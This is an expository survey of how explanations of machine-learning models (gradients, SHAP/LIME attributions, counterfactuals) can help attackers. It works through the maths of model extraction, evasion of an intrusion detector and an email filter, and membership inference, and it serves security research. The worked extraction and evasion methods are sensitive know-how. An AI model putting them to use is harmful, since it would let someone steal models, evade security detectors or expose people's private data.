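# When explaining an AI system makes it less safe: trade-offs between explanation and security

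## What explanations disclose, and who can use it

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that develops ways to show people why a model produced a given output. Users, auditors and regulators want explanations because a modern model consists of learned numbers, often millions of them, that nobody can interpret directly. An explanation here means information about why a model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general, that someone releases in addition to the output. Explanations are one kind of transparency measure, which is anything that lets people outside the development team learn how an AI system works or why it gave an output. Publishing a model's weights is another. Transparency measures make systems easier to check and correct, but some of the people who receive the information will want to copy the model, recover its training data or evade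 it.

Protection devices in electrical substations, for example, exchange short status messages over a protocol called GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event). The messages must arrive within milliseconds, so the protocol has no built-in encryption or authentication. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for attacks on this traffic. It uses two autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input and then try to rebuild it, trained on normal traffic from a working high-voltage substation. One handles the counters inside the messages and the other handles timing and volume. They rebuild normal traffic almost intact but distort unusual traffic, and the detector raises an alarm when the distortion passes a threshold.

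The detector splits the distortion by feature to show analysts what set off an alarm. Each feature contributes $(x-\hat{x})^2$, where $x$ is its observed value and $\hat{x}$ its rebuilt value. When attackers suppressed or falsified messages, the dominant features were the progress of the sequence number, which counts retransmissions, and the largest jump in the state number, which should change only when a device's status does. In flooding attacks, the number of packets and the messages' permitted lifetime contributed more, especially over longer time windows.

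Suppose an intruder on the network can see the same display. From an alarm alone, the intruder learns only that the attempt was detected. The display also ranks the features that gave the attempt away, so next time the intruder can keep the counters in order and make changes elsewhere. Raw contributions would reveal more than percentages. An intruder who knows a feature's value $x$ in their own traffic, and how the detector scales it, can use the contribution $c$ to narrow the detector's expected value to two possibilities, $\hat{x} = x \pm \sqrt{c}$. The intruder can also average the contributions to get the score, and the threshold can be no higher than the lowest score that sets off an alarm. The intruder must still write messages that do damage while looking orderly, so a successful attack is not guaranteed. Lozano-Paredes and colleagues designed the breakdown for defenders reviewing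 an event and did not examine what an intruder could learn from it.

Such displays are normal in the field. The survey *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (2022) describes frameworks that put an explanation next to each alert to help experts make security decisions.

### The general claim

*Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) was an early general statement of the concern that explanations might make a system less secure. It responded to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, by proposing a similar programme for security. Researchers on automated planning already wanted planners to report why a goal was out of reach, and Bender, Kot and Gehrke had designed a database that, when it refused a query, listed the extra permissions needed to allow it. Viganò and Magazzeni objected that in a more general security system,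 such an explanation might reveal security-sensitive information.

Viganò and Magazzeni give the example of a login page. Someone trying to log in as another person can learn from a specific error message that no such user exists, that the password is wrong, or that the account lacks the privileges for some action. A designer could replace all of these messages with "login failed", but then an honest user who has mistyped a name gets no help either. Viganò and Magazzeni saw no way to avoid this trade-off, because if an explanation is incomplete, people will ignore it or it will not fully serve its purpose. They also counted attackers among the parties who want explanations, because an attacker wants to know why the last attempt failed, which is what the substation display shows.

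That paper argues from examples and reports no measurements. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation from Karlsruhe, tested the idea with attacks on learned models in power-grid settings, and describes explainability as a "security-relevant interface". Exposure may also grow, according to the dissertation, because the EU's AI Act stresses transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, including energy networks. As operators deploy explanation tools to comply, the output may reach outside auditors and the firms that integrate the systems. Sánchez Collado explicitly does not claim that explainability is inherently insecure. Likewise, whether an error message on the login page does harm depends on what it discloses and to whom.

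### What each kind of explanation adds

A classifier takes a list of features that describe a case and returns a label, or a confidence score for each possible label. Take a made-up lender whose model computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 40,$$

with both amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 scores −15 and gets a refusal. Real models have many more features and mostly curved boundaries, but two features and a straight line are enough to see what the different explanations give away.

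The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes. For an image classifier, it has a value for every pixel, and people usually view it as a saliency map laid over the image. The lender's gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt for every applicant, so one gradient and one score together reveal the entire formula. A neural network's gradient holds only near the input where it was computed, so an attacker needs more of them.

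A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a common method, averages the change in the output from adding a feature to each possible set of the other features. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and a score of 20. Compared with that average, the refused applicant's income contributes −20 and the debt −15, which lowers the score from 20 to −15. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and reports that model's weights.

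An attribution can endanger the lender's model or the applicant's privacy, depending on what its holder already knows. Someone who knows the applicant's income and the average can divide the attribution, −20, by the gap between them, −10, to get the model's weight, 2. If they know the weight and the average instead, they can divide −20 by 2 to get the gap, then add it to the average to get the applicant's income.

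A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. The lender might tell the applicant that a debt of 20 would have been low enough, or an income of 57.5 high enough. Advice like this is popular because the applicant can act on it. It also reveals points exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal. If the model has two features and a straight boundary, two such points determine the whole line.

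The explanations so far concern one decision at a time. A global surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the original across all inputs, so publishing one discloses an approximation of the entire decision logic. Training-example influence relates an output to the training records that most affected it. If the lender discloses that three earlier defaults weighed heavily in this refusal, it reveals information about three borrowers who have no part in the transaction. Computing influence usually requires access to the model and its training process.

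*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research, represents an explanation of input $x$ as $e(x) = \phi(f_D, x; R)$, where $f_D$ is a model trained on data $D$ and $R$ is anything else the method uses, such as reference data or gradients. In the lender's attributions, $R$ is the average applicant, so an explanation can leak facts about the reference data even where the model and the applicant's data reveal nothing.

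A review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations found no kind of explanation that was unsafe in every setting. The risk depended on whether the released information preserved the particular quantity an attack needed. Coverage is uneven, with eight studies using counterfactuals, six using SHAP-type values and six using raw gradients. Hardly any mature privacy attacks use explanations of text and language models, but this thin evidence does not show that those explanations are safe.

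### Safety, security and privacy

People often use "safety" for all the harms at issue here, which makes the trade-off hard to see. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs, goals and conditions, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

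They illustrate this with message transmission. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, catches accidental noise, but anyone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code prevents this because computing it requires a secret key, which the forger lacks. By the same logic, a developer who has tested an attribution display only on ordinary faults has not shown that it withstands deliberate manipulation.

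According to Lin and colleagues, transparency creates a tension because developers increase it for safety, to debug a system and earn trust, but may reveal the model's vulnerabilities in doing so. Attackers who exploit those vulnerabilities can then make the system less safe. Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it, and poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. Either would be a security failure at the substation and could cause an outage. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. It first harms the owner by exposing a trade secret, but an attacker can also use the copy to practise attacks.

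The privacy at stake is that of the people whose data trained the model or whose case it is judging. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) treat privacy as a value separate from fairness and transparency, and hold that explanations inherently reveal information. They point out that privacy and transparency can conflict for a single person, who expects a system to keep their data from others and also expects to understand how it used them.

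Two kinds of attack matter most for privacy. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was used to train a model, which is damaging when, for example, every training record belongs to a patient with one disease. Model inversion means using what a model releases to reconstruct all or part of a private record, whether or not that record was in the training set. The loan applicant's income leaked from an explanation of the applicant's own query, so a guarantee that covers only training records would not have protected it.

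### Marginal leakage

An attack that succeeds against a model with explanations has not thereby shown that the explanations helped. Many attacks work on outputs alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore take as the baseline the same attacker without the explanation, and define the difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$M$ measures the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries the attacker may send. The marginal leakage is how much better an attack does with the explanation than without it, with everything else held fixed. Suppose an attacker with 500 queries could build a copy that agrees with the original on 80% of cases using labels alone, and on 90% using labels and attributions. The marginal leakage with 500 queries would then be ten percentage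 points. For measures where lower is better for the attacker, such as reconstruction error, the sign flips.

The choice of $M$ depends on the attacker's goal. For model extraction, it can be the copy's agreement with the original model after a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries saved in reaching a fixed level of agreement. For membership inference, Oksuz and colleagues favour the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, because an average can hide an attack that is highly accurate for a few people and no better than chance for the rest.

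Marginal leakage also depends heavily on the query budget. Suppose the lender's service returns exact scores. An attacker can query one applicant, then the same applicant with income raised by one, then with debt raised by one, and the differences between the scores are the gradient. If the service returns the gradient as an explanation, the attacker needs only one query. The explanation therefore makes a large difference to an attacker limited to one query, but none to an attacker who can make three. With a thousand features, the attacker would need 1,001 queries without the explanation and still only one with it, which may decide whether the attack is practical.

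Many published attacks do not isolate the effect of the explanation, because their designers were trying to build a better attack. A new attack tends to include other changes, such as a new optimiser, a better way of choosing queries or a different architecture for the copy, and its reported improvement combines their effects with that of the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues give the example of a membership-inference attack by Liu and colleagues, which used explanations to decide which parts of an image to disturb. A version without explanations also improved substantially on older attacks, so some of the gain came from the disturbance procedure. Yan and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by running the same training design with predictions only and then with predictions plus explanations.

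Two attackers with the same budget of 100 queries can receive very different amounts of information, because one request for a SHAP or LIME explanation may trigger many evaluations of the model, and one gradient response may contain thousands of numbers. The choice of baseline can also overstate how much explanations leak, since an attack built around them may work poorly when they are removed. For someone deciding whether to release explanations, the relevant measure is the gain over the best attack available without them.

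### How an attacker comes to hold an explanation

An attacker has to obtain an explanation before using it. Oksuz and colleagues found five ways to do this, called acquisition paths, in the studies they reviewed.

The simplest way for an attacker to get an explanation is to query a deployed system that returns one with its answer. The lender provides such an explanation whenever it tells a rejected applicant how low their debt would have had to be for approval.

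An attacker can also derive an explanation without the service's cooperation, for instance by training a stand-in model on the target's answers and then explaining the stand-in. Switching off the explanation feature doesn't prevent this. The substation may well be exposed in this way, because GOOSE messages travel unencrypted to many devices at once and Lozano-Paredes and colleagues trained their detector on recorded normal traffic alone. An intruder who can record that traffic could plausibly train a similar detector and read the contributions from it.

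An attacker can exploit an explanation that a service legitimately gave to someone else, obtaining it from a shared screenshot, an intercepted message or a breached archive. In an attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker first sends their own queries to the service to learn how its explanations relate to inputs, then uses that relation to reconstruct a stranger's data from the stranger's report. Limiting the number of queries is a weak protection here, because the attacker doesn't get the stranger's report by querying the service.

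Developers and model owners with privileged access can compute quantities that no public service returns. One is self-influence, the effect of a training record on the model's error for that same record, which can reveal that the record was in the training data. A successful attack that uses privileged access is weak evidence of the risk from a public explanation service, so Oksuz and colleagues separate these results from others.

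The remaining path is a published global artefact, such as a surrogate model that an organisation releases so outsiders can inspect its decision logic. Anyone can study it offline for as long as they like, with no query limit, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to identify the caller who requests an explanation, the data subject whose record it explains, and the adversary. At the lender's website, one person can fill all three roles. With a leaked report, the data subject is a stranger to the adversary. At the substation, the intruder supplies the traffic, the detector's explanation goes to an analyst, and the intruder gains only by seeing the analyst's screen. This case is closest to the leaked report, although the data are the intruder's own.

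Security papers usually reduce all this to two labels: "black-box", where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and "white-box", where the attacker can see the model's internals. These labels conflate what the attacker knows about the internals with what the interface returns. A service can keep its weights secret and still return an input gradient with every answer. An attacker who queries that service receives more than "black-box" suggests but lacks the access to the weights that "white-box" implies. Neither label fits a thief who has a customer's report but has never queried the model.

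Oksuz and colleagues replace the two labels with six items that describe an attack: the goal and the asset at stake, knowledge of the model, the form of the prediction output, the acquisition path, auxiliary data, and the query budget together with the freedom to adapt queries. Results from two studies are comparable only if the studies match on the items relevant to the goal, and in this literature they often do not.

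### Explanation influence

Marginal leakage counts only what an attacker gains, but explanations also affect their intended readers. Explanation influence is any change that showing an explanation makes to what an attacker can do or to what an operator decides. The operator is whoever acts on the output, such as the analyst at the substation or a clinician using a diagnostic tool.

The effect on operators can also be measured by comparing the decisions they make from the output and explanation with those they make from the output alone. Explanations can make these decisions better or worse. Datta and colleagues warn that explanations can mislead even a trained audience. Readers may come to trust a faulty model when an explanation confirms their own opinion, and data scientists may overtrust interpretability tools whose output they do not properly understand.

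An intruder could also exploit what an analyst has learned from a system's explanations. In the substation study's test with falsified messages and one-second windows, the network that monitors counters and the one that monitors timing each raised 7 true alarms, but the timing network also raised 618 false ones, while the counter network raised none. An analyst using such a system will soon learn to discount alarms that the display attributes to timing. Nobody in that study tried to exploit this habit, but an intruder who had seen the display could try to keep the counters in order so that any alarm would be attributed to timing. The analyst would then have a plausible reason to dismiss a real attack.

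## Copying a model from its explanations

An attacker can copy a model without seeing any explanations, by sending it inputs, recording its answers and training another model on the pairs. This may take thousands or even millions of queries, because each answer carries little information. The owner may also charge for queries, cap them or notice the traffic. With explanations, the attacker often needs fewer queries, and a single query is enough to copy the simplest models.

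### One gradient from a logistic model

Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no decisions, adds up weighted features and converts the total $z$ into a probability $p$:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a service uses the weights (2, −1) and an intercept $b$ of 0.5. The attacker knows that the service runs a logistic model with two features but doesn't know these three numbers. They send the input (1, 1), for which $z = 1.5$ and $p \approx 0.818$.

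If the service returns only the label "yes", the attacker learns that $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is positive, which is true of infinitely many models. If it returns the probability, the attacker can convert it back to $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.5$ and learn that $w_1 + w_2 + b = 1.5$. That is one equation with three unknowns, so they need at least two more queries.

If the service also returns the input gradient, the attacker can stop after the first query. The gradient of a logistic model is its weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$:

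$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(w_1, w_2) \approx 0.149 \times (2, -1) \approx (0.298, -0.149)$$

The attacker knows $p$, so they can calculate the 0.149 and divide the gradient by it to get the weights, 2 and −1. At the input (1, 1), the weights contribute 2 − 1 = 1 to $z$, and the remaining 0.5 is the intercept.

As with the lender's model, an explanation reduces the number of queries an attacker needs by more when the model has more features. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, considered a logistic model for MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. An attacker who sees the gradient can identify all 784 weights with one query, while an attacker who sees only the model's outputs needs 784.

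The calculation needs reasonably precise numbers. Where the model is very confident, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and so is the gradient. At the input (5, 1), the example model's gradient rounds to zero at three decimal places, so the attacker would learn nothing about the weights from it. They would have to try an input on which the model is less confident.

### Networks with a hidden layer

Milli and colleagues also worked out how many gradients an attacker needs to copy a neural network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $d$ input features:

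$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^\top x,\, 0)$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights $A_i$, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). Each unit with a positive output adds $w_iA_i$ to the gradient, and the others add nothing. The gradient therefore stays constant until a unit switches on or off, when it jumps by that unit's $w_iA_i$.

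The attack finds the jumps by picking a random line through the space of inputs, comparing the gradients at two distant points on it, and repeatedly halving the interval until two points very close together have different gradients. Almost certainly, only one unit has switched on or off between them. If the gradient is (3, 1) on one side and (1, 2) on the other, that unit contributes either (2, −1) or (−2, 1). The attack continues along the line until it has found all $h$ units, then uses the network's outputs at a further set of points to determine the sign of each unit's contribution.

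The number of queries in the attack of Milli and colleagues grows no faster than $h \log h$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units. It doesn't depend on the number of input features, $d$, because each gradient covers all of them. An attacker who sees only outputs gets one number per query and has to determine about $dh$ weights, so they need on the order of $dh$ queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights to find. Based only on how many numbers each query returns, an attacker needs at least 100 queries with gradients and 78,500 without them. The attack of Milli and colleagues exceeds the minimum for gradients only by a logarithmic factor.

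The proof assumes that each $A_i$ has length one, that no two of them are parallel, and that all of them are linearly independent, so that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'. The first two assumptions don't limit which functions the result covers, because anyone can rescale or merge units without changing what the network computes. Independence does limit the result, because it excludes every network with more hidden units than input features, and many networks are like this. The attacker must also be able to send any input and receive exact gradients and outputs.

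### Larger image classifiers

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues had no such algorithm. Instead, they trained a copy to match the target's outputs and gradients together, and compared it with a copy trained on outputs alone. (They call the output-only requests "membership queries", a term from learning theory that has nothing to do with membership inference.)

On MNIST, copying a small convolutional network, the usual design for images, to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of only about 10. Gradients helped very little when the attacker guessed the design wrong and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Even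 these deeper networks are small by current standards, so the hundredfold saving from 2018 is a poor guide to how much gradients would help in copying a large model today.

Smoothing saliency maps seems to do little to protect a model from being copied. Services that offer these maps often smooth them first, for example with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of the input. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between copying a model from SmoothGrad maps and copying it from raw gradients.

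Attackers may also lack suitable images to send. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 output-only queries reached 71%. Later attacks replaced the noise with a generator, a second network that learns to produce informative inputs. To improve the generator, attackers need to know how the target's output changes with its input, which they must estimate from many extra queries if they have no explanations. MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues, gets this information from gradient explanations instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same kind of attack without explanations needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%.

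Even after an eightfold reduction, the attack needs a very large number of queries. At ten queries a second, 2.5 million would take about three days and 20 million more than three weeks. Smoothing also mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. MEGEX could use SmoothGrad maps of clothing and house-number images, but the maps worked less well on CIFAR-10. Whether a processed gradient is safe to release therefore seems to depend on the attack and the data.

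In the like-for-like comparison by Yan and colleagues, feature-importance maps raised the copy's accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing images, but by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The gains were probably smaller on the easier images because predictions alone already produce a good copy. Ma and colleagues later extended the approach to networks that classify graphs. In one test on NCI109, a collection of chemical compounds, explanations raised the copy's agreement with the target by 11.59 points, though the gain varied with the network and the explanation method. These gains are useful to an attacker, but exact gradients reduce the work of copying a logistic model far more.

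### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

An organisation is more likely to show a loan applicant a counterfactual explanation than a gradient, and counterfactuals help an attacker in a different way. A classifier's labels change only at its decision boundary, so a copy with the same boundary will give the same labels everywhere. An attacker learns from an ordinary query which side of the boundary one point lies on, but not how far away the boundary is. A counterfactual adds a nearby point on the other side, so the attacker knows that the boundary passes between the two.

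Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, turned this into an attack. They sent records to a target model, collected a label and a counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on both. Half of the training points lie on each side of the boundary, even if almost all of the original records received the same decision. Their main test targeted a small neural network trained on Adult Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured success by agreement, the share of test records on which the copy and the target gave the same answer. Agreement depended on how much the attacker knew about the training data.

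| What the attacker knows about the training data | Agreement after 100 queries | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has a sample of similar records | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed, but not how features go together | 86% | about 93% |
| Knows nothing and sends random inputs | 82% | 84–86% |

Without counterfactuals, a copy trained on 8,059 labelled records agreed with the target on only 81% of cases. This is a weak baseline for judging how much counterfactuals help, because the copy was only 76% accurate, against 85% for the target. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always gave the lower answer would have been just as accurate. If that is roughly what this copy did, an attacker could get 81% agreement with no queries, and the 84–86% that an uninformed attacker reached with counterfactuals is a small improvement.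 Attackers who knew something about the data did much better.

The same problem affects their test on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Copies trained on the same records without counterfactuals agreed with the target on 71% or 85% of cases, depending on which network designs the attacker tried. Counterfactuals raised agreement above both figures, to about 93%, but it is unclear from these results how much they improve on a copy trained well without them.

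The copies improved further when each query returned several varied counterfactuals, which give an applicant more ways to change the decision. An attacker can also request the counterfactual of a counterfactual, as Wang and colleagues do in their DualCF attack. This second counterfactual is on the same side of the decision boundary as the original record but usually much closer to the boundary, so the copy has less room to misplace it.

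### Exact recovery of linear models and trees

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that one counterfactual can be enough to reveal a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, exactly. The number of queries needed depends on how the service measures the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

The made-up lender from earlier, which approves anyone for whom 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 40, refuses an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25. If the lender measures distance in a straight line, the counterfactual, which is the nearest approved applicant, has an income of about 52.31 and a debt of about 21.54. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change, (2.31, −3.46), points in the direction of the weights, and its two parts are in the ratio 2 to −3. The counterfactual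 also lies on the boundary, so putting its values into 2 × income − 3 × debt gives the threshold of 40, and the attacker has the complete rule from one answer.

If the lender instead adds up the changes in each feature and minimises the total, the counterfactual reduces the debt to 20 and leaves the income unchanged, because a change in debt has the larger effect. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and that debt carries at least as much weight as income, but not the ratio of the two weights. Otto and colleagues showed that $p + 1$ such counterfactuals are enough to copy a model with $p$ features. A developer might choose the distance measure for convenience, but that choice determines whether an attacker needs one query or about a hundred to copy a model with a hundred features.

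They also considered robust counterfactuals, which lie some distance from the boundary so that a small change in the applicant's circumstances won't reverse the decision. With these, the attacker needs one more ordinary query for the straight-line distance and twice as many queries in total for the other kind of distance, so they slow the attacker down only slightly.

An attacker who cannot choose the queries, for instance because they have only a collection of other people's reports, can still work out many decisions without knowing the weights. The lender's refused applicant is at a straight-line distance of about 4.2 from the nearest approval, so the lender will also refuse anyone within that distance of this applicant. Otto and colleagues show how to combine many such facts and find every other case whose decision those facts determine.

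These results depend on features being able to take any value and on the service returning the exact closest counterfactual. Real features include whole numbers and categories, and common tools only search for a good counterfactual, which may not be the closest. An attacker would then get only an approximate direction. The method also recovers only the boundary, so the copy makes the same decisions as the original but may give different confidence scores.

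Decision trees are vulnerable for another reason. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, such as whether the applicant's debt exceeds 20. A counterfactual that changes only the debt, and only just enough to alter the outcome, reveals both the feature and the threshold. The attacker can divide the possible inputs at that threshold and repeat the process in each part. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), Khouna and colleagues recovered entire trees from counterfactuals, as well as random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. In many settings, their attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for services that return predictions without counterfactuals.

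Khouna and colleagues checked these copies on points spread evenly over all possible inputs as well as on ordinary test data. The extra check matters because a rare branch of a tree may apply to nobody in the test data, so a copy could lack that branch and still seem perfect. An attacker might be interested in those unusual cases.

Counterfactuals have so far produced approximate copies of neural networks. In 2024, Dissanayake and Dutta showed that enough of the closest counterfactuals can trace a model's decision boundary if it curves in only one direction. For more general models, they could guarantee a level of agreement between the copy and the original that depends on how sharply the two models' outputs can change with their inputs.

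### Attributions as a guide to queries

Few models are as simple as the lender's, whose weights an attacker can calculate from an attribution. For most models, SHAP and LIME scores are more useful for choosing the next query. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), also led by Oksuz, presents an attack that uses them this way. The attacker starts with a few records and asks for a label and an explanation for each. They then change the features that the explanation ranks highest, to move each record towards or across the model's decision boundary, and send the altered records as new queries. Finally, they train a copy on everything they have collected.

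For the lender's refused applicant, the attributions are −20 for income and −15 for debt. An attacker using this method would probably raise the income first. If the new query is approved, the boundary lies between the two incomes, and the attacker has found it without trying changes that make no difference. This saves few queries with two features, but it could save many with fifty features of which only five matter.

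The AUTOLYCUS attack produced copies that closely matched the target models on several of the six datasets tested. It needed 100 queries to copy a logistic regression model on breast cancer data. According to the paper, it used fewer queries than attacks that aim at exact reconstruction, for copies of comparable accuracy. But an approximate copy is easier to make than an exact one, so this comparison doesn't show how much the explanations reduced the number of queries.

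AUTOLYCUS failed on images when SHAP and LIME scored individual pixels. A single pixel usually has very little effect on the output, so knowing which one matters most hardly helps the attacker. Scores for larger regions, such as an eye or a wheel, might be more useful both to an attacker and to the people the explanations are meant for.

Complex decision trees were also difficult to copy, because an explanation describes the model near one record and a large tree may treat distant records quite differently. To reach all the branches, the attacker needs a larger and more varied set of starting records, which someone without access to similar data may not have. Attacks that use counterfactuals have recovered such trees exactly, so how hard a tree is to copy depends on which kind of explanation its owner releases.

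### Rehearsing attacks on a copy

A copy threatens safety mainly because an attacker can practise on it unnoticed. Attempts to fool a live system leave records, and repeated failures may alert someone. With a copy on their own computer, the attacker can make as many attempts as they like and send the real system only the inputs that fooled the copy. They can also use the copy's weights to compute its gradients for any input, even if the original service never returned gradients. Aïvodji and colleagues describe extraction as often a first step towards finding inputs that the target misclassifies, or towards reconstructing private data.

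An attacker planning to evade a model needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original, whereas a thief who wants to sell a rival service would be happy with a copy that corrected some of them. Average agreement is an imperfect measure of how useful a copy is for evasion. A copy that agrees with the target on 93% of ordinary records may disagree with it on the unusual records an attacker would build. Most of these extraction studies did not test whether attacks prepared on their copies worked against the originals.

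A flaw in an email filter shows how copying a model can help attackers evade it. Proofpoint's filter scores incoming email and blocks messages that look like spam or an attack. It included these scores in each message's headers, the technical information sent with an email. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, anyone who collected the scores could build a copy of the classifier. They could then use what they learned from the copy to write emails that scored better, with the aim of getting malicious ones delivered. The flaw affected versions up to September 2019.

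The AI Vulnerability Database entry, AVID (2023), adds that the filter gave each word a score and marked an email as spam if its total score was too low. An attacker who knew which words raised the score could add them to a malicious message. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* attributes the work to researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security, who did it as an exercise and reportedly got emails past the live filter. The NIST entry confirms that the classifier could be copied but doesn't record whether any malicious email arrived.

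The headers disclosed scores but no explanations, so the researchers needed the copy to work out which features of an email mattered. A feature attribution for each message would have given them much of that information directly. But the lack of explanations did not protect the filter, because its ordinary output was enough to copy it.

It is less clear how serious the flaw was. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 3.7 out of 10 in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), which counts as low, although an older version of the same scale put it at medium. Proofpoint pointed out in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that customers commonly use the engine, MLX, together with another scoring service. An email written to score well on a copy of MLX might still have failed the other check, which the researchers had not copied.

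## Recovering personal data from explanations

Explanations can help attackers copy a model, and they can also expose the personal data of people whose records were used to train it and of people it is used to assess. Protecting the first group does not protect the second, as the loan applicant's leaked income showed.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on past patients' records and uses it to score new patients. The hospital could train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can affect it, so that the model reveals little about who was in the training data. This doesn't protect new patients, because their records weren't in that data. The explanation of a new patient's score depends on their age and test results however the hospital trained the model.

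### The spread of the explanation scores

Membership inference works because many models do better on their training records than on new ones. In the simplest attack, which uses no explanation, the attacker measures the model's error (its loss) on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is low. To do this, the attacker needs the correct answer for the record, such as whether a patient later returned to hospital, and may not have it.

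Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that an explanation can sometimes stand in for the correct answer. They measured how widely the scores in an explanation spread around their average:

$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score for feature $i$ and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average score. A small spread suggests that the record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, a small change in any feature hardly affects the output, so the gradient is close to zero for every feature.

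In the two-feature logistic model from the previous section, the gradient at the input (1, 1) is about (0.298, −0.149), which gives a spread of about 0.1. At (5, 1), much further from the boundary, the spread is practically zero. An attacker would guess that (5, 1) was in the training data and (1, 1) was not. Either guess could be wrong, because new records can also lie far from the boundary.

To decide how small a spread suggests that a record was in the training data, the attacker can train a shadow model with the same design as the target on similar data they already hold. The attacker knows which records trained the shadow model, so they can find the threshold that best separates those records from others and apply it to the target. Shokri and colleagues found that three shadow models gave almost the best threshold possible.

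The attack was tested on six datasets. Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient's spread reveal members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Type of shopper | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas | Main procedure in a hospital stay | 98% | 52% | Yes |
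| CIFAR-100 | Object in a photograph (100 classes) | 97% | 29% | At or near chance |
| CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph (10 classes) | 93% | 53% | At or near chance |
| Hospital | Readmission of a diabetic patient | 64% | 61% | At or near chance |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 85% | 85% | At or near chance |

The Hospital and Adult models performed almost the same on training records and new ones, which left little difference for any attack to detect, and the attack using the loss failed on them too. The image models did much better on their training data than on new images, but the spread of the gradient varied so much between images that it predicted membership poorly. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues also found almost no link between the size of the gradient and membership with up to about 100 features, but a clearer one with 1,000 to 10,000.

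Even on Purchase and Texas, the explanation could add little to what an attacker already knew. Shokri and colleagues detected no further leakage from the explanation when the attacker already had the loss. The spread of the model's confidence scores across the possible labels worked nearly as well as the loss, and an attacker can use it without knowing the correct answer. If a service already returns all those scores, adding gradients may therefore reveal little more about membership. The explanation matters more if the service otherwise returns only a label.

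The attack did no better than guessing with SmoothGrad or LIME explanations. Shokri and colleagues suspected that this was because both methods query the model on altered inputs unlike its training data, where its behaviour reveals little about what it memorised. The evidence that LIME resists the attack was weak, though. Because LIME is slow to compute, they used models trained on only 1,000 records, and at that size the gradient attack also failed on Purchase. Only the Texas result, where the attack worked with gradients but not with LIME, suggests that LIME leaks less.

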